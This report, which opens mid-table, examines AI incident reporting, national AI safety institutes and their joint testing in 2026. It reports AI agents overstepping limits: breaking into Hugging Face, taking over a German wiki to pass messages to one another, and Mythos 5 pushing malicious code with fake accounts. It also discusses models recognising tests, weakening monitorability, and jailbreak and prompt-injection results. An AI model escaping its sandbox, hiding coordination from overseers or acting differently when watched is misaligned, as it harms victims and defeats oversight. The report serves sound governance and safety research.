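| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | Observation inside the company; the significance did not reach those who led the response in July |
| 16 July | The public learned that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's website; the company also told law enforcement but did not know whose model it was |
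| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible | An internal security alert the day before |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public learned of OpenAI's role | Direct contact and a public statement |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified its three cases, the earliest from April | A review of 141,006 test runs, begun the day before |
| 27 July | Two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the intrusions | Direct contact; Anthropic could not reach the third |
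| 30 July | The public learned of Anthropic's cases | Anthropic's website |
| 5 August | The public learned of more cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic agents, and of one involving Meta | Disclosures by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute; a press report on Meta |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki | Outside researchers had found it |
| 23 September | The public learned that an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government health statistics database | The prime minister's press conference in New York |

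*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covers the August disclosures. The British institute had found 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in its own cyber tests, according to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) includes the Australian case.

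Most of this information travelled through company websites, direct messages and the press. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A shared channel might have shortened that delay by giving Hugging Face's evidence to every developer running similar tests.

It would not have fixed the earlier failures inside OpenAI. The company says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI wasn't running such monitoring on these tests. It also admits the warning signs in May should have led to an earlier response.

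Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement is the best evidence for sharing incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after the announcement and within another day had found three intrusions, one of them months old. The two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might have found out much later.

### What the international mechanisms did

The European Commission was the first international body to learn of the incidents. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to the online news report *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official did not rule out more formal action.

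OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission about the German wiki, where its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two gaps in the rules. First, the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. Second, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for internal research and never released. If the Commission accepted that argument, a developer might not have to report an accident with an unreleased model to the AI Office, even if it was the developer's worst accident and involved its most capable model.

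The Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

The OECD's monitor recorded the events after the press had covered them. The entry that Régis et al. link to is dated 8 October, although the monitor may have earlier ones. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. This method suits an event that makes the news once, such as a car crash, but Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission came five days apart. Unless the merging step joined them, the database would list an attack by an unknown agent and OpenAI's admission as separate events.

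The UN became involved about two months after the breach, when its scientific panel published a brief on AI agents and the Security Council met.

### Proposals for a shared system

Four speakers at the Council's meeting on 23 September asked for better incident reporting, according to Xinhua, but their requests differed.

Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security", which would presumably exclude most of what the OECD counts.

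Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, went furthest by suggesting that companies be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. His company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 events in its own logs, but only OpenAI held the records from the agents' side, including their written reasoning. Traces would let outsiders check a developer's account of an incident, but they could also show attackers how to repeat it.

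That month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The United States and China have their own narrow deal on AI incidents.

None of these proposals settles whether harmless misbehaviour counts as an incident. OpenAI raised that question after the wiki case. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as writing that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. The company also promised a framework within weeks. A developer's own framework could be a useful first draft, but the developer would also be deciding which of its failures the public hears about.

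The wiki case also supports Dixon and Frase's argument in *AI Incidents* (2025) for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Outside researchers found the wiki, and a system that accepts reports only from developers would not have accepted one from them.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of reporting. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report near misses to NASA since 1976. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, removes names and other identifying details and publishes the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. This gives pilots a good reason to report errors that nobody else noticed.

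International aviation rules also require states to investigate accidents and the most serious near misses independently, and the country that made the aircraft has a right to take part. The stated purpose is to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame.

AI has no neutral body to receive reports and no investigator with a right to the evidence. After the breakouts, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and Anthropic approached METR. These outsiders may well do careful work, but they depend on the developer for access. Those who report incidents also have little protection. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice, and the Commission can now fine the companies that report to it.

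### Why companies and security agencies hold back

A developer that reports an intrusion may be supplying evidence to a prosecutor or the victim's lawyers. It also looks worse than a competitor that says nothing. Companies made this objection to the OECD about rankings. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

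Companies can have good reasons to withhold details of an incident. Anthropic released only one redacted transcript at first, saying that more would expose the organisations its models had broken into. OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also run, and publishing details of those flaws before the software's makers could fix them would have helped criminals. AI incident reports can therefore carry risks that a pilot's account of a near miss rarely does, so an AI version of the aviation reporting system would need a confidential stage before anything became public.

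Security agencies have similar concerns, but unlike companies, they may also not want to report a flaw that lets an AI agent into a foreign network because they could use it for spying. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Sharing a report with other countries also reveals what an agency can detect. Agencies would probably share more through a channel limited to close allies, but that would do little to help a private company like Hugging Face, which in July needed to know whose AI agent was in its systems.

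## What do national AI safety institutes learn by testing models?

AI safety institutes test models to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before something goes wrong, preferably while the developer can still fix them before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025.

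### From the access agreement to the report

An evaluation begins with an access agreement between the developer and the institute. It specifies which version of the model the testers will use, how long they can use it, and what they must keep confidential. In the UK and the United States, developers sign these agreements voluntarily.

With black-box access, the most basic kind, testers send the model requests and see only its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's website, argues that thorough evaluations may need more than the ordinary interface companies have promised to provide.

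Testers may also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that the refusal works but not whether the model could have written the program. A criminal who gets around the refusal, or steals the model, could use any such ability.

The institute then chooses a risk and turns it into something measurable. It is too broad to ask whether a model could help a criminal break into a company, so cyber testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network. Biological risks are harder to test because nobody wants to run the realistic version of the task, so testers have to rely on substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory procedures that call for similar skills.

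In capability elicitation, evaluators use prompts, tools and settings to bring out the best a model can do. They might give it hacking software, let it work for longer or rewrite its instructions when it gets stuck. An institute that stops too early could call a model harmless, and users could then get much more out of it a month later. Evaluators can always try another prompt or tool, so a failed attempt shows only that the model couldn't do the task with that amount of help.

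Testers run the same task many times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Scoring is simple when the model either succeeds or fails, as when it has to find a hidden flag in a cybersecurity exercise. For open-ended work, such as advice on a laboratory procedure, human experts or another AI model grade the answers against a list of criteria. Testers then compare the results with those of earlier models or human specialists, because they can tell little from a success rate alone about how much the model would help a criminal.

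The institute usually reports its findings to the developer in more detail than it gives the public, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers and the findings may include commercial secrets. Outsiders therefore sometimes see results without knowing whose model they describe. In December 2026 AISI published results for a recent model under the code name DERWENT without naming its developer, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

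### A cyber test that reached real people

In 2026, AISI ran a capture-the-flag test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately given the model internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

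In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm but classed it as a serious incident.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That rate would be a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves for ordinary customers, who use it with safeguards on and mostly for other kinds of work.

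The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), sheds more light on why this happened. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A simple misunderstanding about what was real therefore doesn't explain all of its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

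AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it has strengthened the barriers and monitoring around them. This protects outsiders, but it may weaken the tests, since an agent that can't reach the internet has one more clue that it is in an artificial environment.

### When a model suspects that it is in a test

Developers and institutes often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. For example, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working,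 which gives a monitor less to read.

The same work includes a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as people intend) in 96% of cases, a result 凤凰网 also reports. It didn't necessarily behave differently in all of those cases, because it may have dismissed the possibility or acted as it would have anyway.

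Testers can't easily measure the effect of a model suspecting that it is being tested. They would want to compare cases in which it suspected a test with cases in which it didn't. But only four of every 100 cases would be available for the second group, and even in those the model might have recognised the test without writing it down.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which tools for reading the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. These made up 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One way to find out would be to suppress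 the relevant internal activity and run the test again. An outside institute could do this only with white-box access, so the terms of the access agreement matter more as models get better at recognising tests.

Tests of ability suffer less from this problem. A model that retrieves the flag has the skill, whatever it concluded about the exercise. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill, because it could be holding back. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Good behaviour in an alignment test is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, although it is the result a developer would most like to cite when releasing a model.

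According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on recognising the evaluation might not.

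### Powers and resources

Most institutes have no legal power over developers. The main exception in the table is the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a technical body.

| Body | Power over developers | Resources | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary agreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed) | None | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Voluntary agreements |
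| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access to models, and impose fines | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its duties | Companies don't need its approval to release a model |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Only with developers' consent |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | None | S$50 million, announced in 2022, for the research centre that became the institute | Only with developers' consent |

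The amounts are from different years and cover different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Even the British budget is small compared with what a frontier developer spends, and the institutes compete with such companies for researchers. The UK opened an office in San Francisco partly because of this competition, according to *AI Safety Institutes*.

Legal power and technical strength don't always go together. The EU has the clearest right to examine a model but must divide its staff between testing, guidance and enforcement. Britain has a large specialist team but no such right. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes its testing body as "tiny".

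### What the new names changed

When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to work on criminal misuse.

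The change affected the institute's work less than the new name might suggest. Its studies of Mythos 5 and of monitoring are about whether people can keep AI agents within limits, which was already a central concern of AI safety before the renaming. The clearest loss is government testing for discrimination and similar harms.

The American change was more political. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the centre continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

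It also began assessing rival countries' systems. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

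The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so it had an interest in that result. But DeepSeek's models are free to download, so other researchers can repeat the tests, and the centre didn't need the company's permission to run them.

The centre has been unsettled since then. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By October it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House to work under Kratsios and the national cyber director. A month later, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

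The centre has also stopped publishing its research, ABC News reports. This may matter more to other countries than either change of name, because their citizens also use American models and their own institutes may not get the same access. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

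### The US testing framework of August 2026

President Trump ordered a separate testing framework on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and the White House announced on 3 August that it was finished. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tests measure how well advanced American models can hack, and participation is voluntary for companies.

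A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

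The US government has kept most of the important details of its voluntary AI testing framework to itself. The benchmarks and the thresholds for which models are covered are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework as a whole isn't classified, but the White House would not release it. Officials didn't immediately explain how they would report results or which metrics they would use, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). They also gave no start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

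Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training a model to pass the test, and a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers if published. Neither reason justifies withholding who takes part, how long the tests last or what happens after a bad result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. Foreign institutes can't reuse the tests either.

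The White House didn't publish a list of participants with the announcement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, Constantin reports, and the White House invited all three to a meeting on 4 August. Meta confirmed that it was also invited, according to 财联社's *白宫将于周二会晤AI巨头 讨论前沿模型安全测试框架* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The invited companies haven't necessarily submitted models.

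The framework also covers only part of what went wrong in the summer. OpenAI's agents needed hacking skill to break into Hugging Face, but they also went outside the limits of their test, which a benchmark of hacking skill could miss. The White House has since turned to the companies' own arrangements as well. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that American developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

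### Does testing work without legal force?

Critics of voluntary testing point out that the developer controls the terms. It can offer an older version of the model, allow only a few days for testing or decline to take part. An institute also has a reason not to embarrass a developer whose next model it hopes to test. Voluntary testing has the same self-selection problem as the OECD's questionnaire.

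Supporters can reply that voluntary access has led to repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack combining these flaws with another weakness succeeded about 50% of the time, and could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using during a session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

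The same month, Anthropic described a deeper change that it had put into use because of government testing. The British and American testers had examined several versions of its system for blocking jailbreaks, some before the company released the models. They found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards because patching that single route would have left similar ones open.

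AISI's figures suggest that safeguards have improved more widely. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. Developers were also working on safeguards for their own reasons, so AISI can't take credit for all of the improvement.

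The accounts of repairs come largely from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative and can choose which findings to describe. None of these cases shows that an institute's test delayed or stopped a release. Developers could fix the faults quickly, or at least without giving up the product. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would test a company's willingness to cooperate much more.

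Legal powers would help most when a company refuses to hand over an unreleased model. Without them, the British and American testers would have to wait for the model's release and test the public version. Officials with a right of access would still need staff who can elicit a model's abilities, and a model can detect a compulsory test as easily as a voluntary one.

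## How do the national institutes work together?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the testing bodies of nine countries and the EU. Its main work is agreeing on methods, because a British test result is useful in Nairobi or Tokyo only if testers there know how the British team got it.

### From Seoul to San Diego

The Network goes back to the Seoul summit, where ten countries and the EU signed a Statement of Intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. Six months later the institutes launched the Network in San Francisco. Their founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), set out four areas of work:

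- research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint tests
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- help for countries at all levels of development to take part

Each of the four includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members can't hold each other to much.

The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but have no seats of their own. Germany decided to create an institute only in June 2026, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). India, which hosted the 2026 summit, is not a member. Neither is China, which has its own body for this work, nor any country in Latin America or the Middle East.

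Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. There they dropped "safety" from the Network's name, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK's institute can't compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so being coordinator doesn't let it obtain them for other members.

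### Three joint exercises

Members have tested models together in three exercises, the last in two parts. Each time, they were more interested in learning about testing than in the models' scores. The table draws on the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

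| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Comparison with correct answers |
| Languages, published February 2025 | All except the US; Singapore ran the main tests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages | An AI judge and human annotators |
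| Agents: fraud and data leaks, published July 2025 | All except the US, led by Singapore | Two unnamed models, one large and closed, one smaller and open | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Two AI judges and human annotators |
| Agents: hacking, published July 2025 | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis | Two unnamed open models | 119 capture-the-flag exercises | Whether the agent found the flag |

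The ten languages in the second exercise were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The third exercise dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Members published the third exercise to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States took part only in the pilot, although the hacking tests used code from its testing centre.

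### One model, three scores

The pilot is the clearest example of how one model can get different scores in different laboratories. All three institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. They all showed it eight solved examples first and asked it to write out its working. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The scores still differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore's at 89.9%.

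A score on a test like this comes out of several steps:

1. The model writes its working, followed by an answer.
2. Software stops the model if its text reaches a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A program searches the text for the final answer, which is known as parsing.
4. The program compares what it found with the correct answer.

A correct answer can go missing at the second or third step. If the length limit is too low, the text stops before the model gets to its answer. If the program is looking for "1200", it may not recognise "$1,200".

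The three teams shared their code and records, read the model's answers together and traced the gap in their scores to differences in length limits and parsing. After the corrections, Singapore's score for the same model rose by about 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the US team recorded a score of 82.7%, Singapore's 77.5% and the UK's 73.3%, though none of them had made a mistake. The test uses an F1 score, which measures how far the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, France", the answer includes the correct word but half of its words are extra, so it scores about 67%. Instructions that affect how the model words its answers can therefore change its score, even if its understanding stays the same.

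The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American figure is a better guide to what the model can do with help, and the others may be closer to what a casual user would get. Someone who saw only the three percentages might think the teams had tested different models.

### When the judge is also a model

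In the second exercise, the main disagreements were between the AI judge and the human annotators. They differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the tested model then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the human annotators thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

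Annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. But translation didn't always produce an equivalent test. The Canadian team noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there.

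The results for agents looked much worse. On fraud and data leaks, one model passed about 46% of tasks and the other about 23%. These pass rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent failed if it did something harmful but also if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools, and these other failures were common. Canadian testers found that incompetence could also make agents seem safer, because agents working in Farsi sometimes failed to carry out harmful instructions. The testers expected this protection to disappear as the models' Farsi improved.

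In the hacking tests, the choice of benchmark affected scores more than any setting the testers changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped. More randomness in the output made Model E perform worse and had little effect on Model F, though Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing list of key findings.

Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task were to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was really called encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Faults like these can make a model look less capable than it is, and in a hacking test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

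More preparation has not stopped institutes from getting different results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise that South Korea and Singapore ran on their own to test how agents handle private data. They agreed on the models, scenarios, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software to run the tests. On the scenarios Singapore designed, one model completed the task correctly and safely in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's set-up and 35% in South Korea's.

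Almost all of that gap came from whether the model did the job correctly, since both institutes found its handling of private data nearly perfect on those scenarios. One possible cause is that Singapore's software alternated turns between the agent and a simulated user, while South Korea's agent had to decide when to ask the user something. For the other two models, the institutes' results differed by less than four points, so a common method may work well for one model and badly for another.

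### What members agree on

On 13 February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set it up accordingly
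- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts, even on a small budget
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give margins of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures

Few scientists would object to any of this. The members left five questions open, and these have more to do with danger and secrecy. They are whether a test needs a risk model (an explanation of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm), what to prioritise when money is short, what to publish or withhold, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

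Individual members have since proposed answers to three of these questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute suggests starting with the decision a test should inform, and running cheap tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute proposes that tests of whole systems measure how a system reached a result as well as the result. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

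### The first guidance document

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first common guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models. It covers existing automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

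Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the American testing centre. The Network's three principles for designing a test (comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs) follow the draft, and nearly every part of the guidance refers readers to it for more detail. The Network adds fuller advice on elicitation, much of it from the UK's institute. The United States has therefore shaped the common method despite taking part in only one of the three exercises.

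**Objectives and benchmarks.** The guidance recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and then look for a benchmark that measures it. A benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models if they all score near the top, and a model may have seen a public benchmark's answers in training. The guidance also recommends reading the questions where possible, instead of relying on a benchmark's description.

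To keep results comparable, evaluators should always score every model the same way. The guidance addresses the disagreement over the reading test in its advice on instructions to the model, which depends on what evaluators want to know. They should keep a prompt fixed if they want to know how models respond to it, but they may need to adapt it to each model if they want to know the most each one can do.

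**Elicitation.** Evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts until the score improves may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four to explore how the model behaves, 150 to refine the prompts and the last 46 only for the final score. Using only 46 questions makes the final score less precise, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The members describe the proportions as a rule of thumb, and a larger benchmark would leave more questions for the final set.

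Evaluators should begin with small trial runs, ask the model each question several times and keep full records, including the model version, the company hosting it and every setting. When an AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions. Evaluators should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online, and report any signs that the model detected it was being tested.

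The pilot teams would probably have found the parsing problem sooner if they had followed this advice from the start. But the guidance leaves out how to interpret results, red teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and detailed advice on agents. Much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 was in these areas. The members plan to work on agents next.

Some early signs suggest that others are using the Network's work. The Australian government published the guidance on its own website on 24 July, as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, links to the second exercise in its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Neither shows that an evaluator has changed how it tests.

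### What the Network doesn't do

The Network doesn't make rules or certify models. Its members have never published a joint verdict on whether a company should release a model, and their exercises used models that were already available. They published the pilot's scores for a named model, but in later exercises they didn't identify which model got which score, even though they named both models in the second.

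In *Safer together*, a post on the OECD's website before the San Francisco launch, members of the think tank The Future Society called for closer cooperation. They proposed a secretariat, mutual recognition of evaluations and a joint system for responding to incidents. The UK's role as coordinator is the nearest thing to a secretariat. Mutual recognition would spare developers from repeating the same test in several countries, but it is hard to justify while two institutes can get results of 58% and 35% from the same model. The 2026 breakouts would have been an obvious first case for a joint response system.

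Members also have no duty to share confidential findings. The mission statement mentions sharing results from national evaluations only "as appropriate", and what to share was still an open question in 2026. No public record shows members using the Network to exchange confidential results about an unreleased model. They may do so privately, but an institute's agreement with a developer can limit what the institute passes on. A member without its own agreement could therefore learn of a serious weakness only when the public does.

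The problem extends beyond the Network's members. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found particular gaps in sharing information about risks across borders. They also call for evaluations that countries can compare. Beijing's AI safety institute co-led the report, so the Network's central aim has support in China too.

### Why did "safety" go?

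Officially, the new name reflects the Network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. Critics could reasonably see it as a retreat from safety under American pressure, because the United States had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier and hosted the San Diego meeting. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that its centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

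The Network's language changed as well. In 2024 the members wrote about global risks and minimising harm. The British announcement of the new name is mostly about trust and adoption, and it uses the word "safety" only when giving the old name.

The work changed less than the names did. Before any of the renamings, the pilot had already used school maths problems to compare testing methods. An EU regulator and an American centre opposed to regulation can also work together on measurement, since neither has to accept the other's view of what governments should do with the results. If the Network had insisted on the old name, it might have lost the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

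The strongest evidence of a retreat is that the members planned shared approaches to interpreting tests of advanced systems in 2024, but left interpretation out of their 2026 guidance. They may return to it, but for now two institutes could follow the same method, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Political pressure and the search for common ground probably both contributed to the change, because American priorities helped determine what the members could still agree on.

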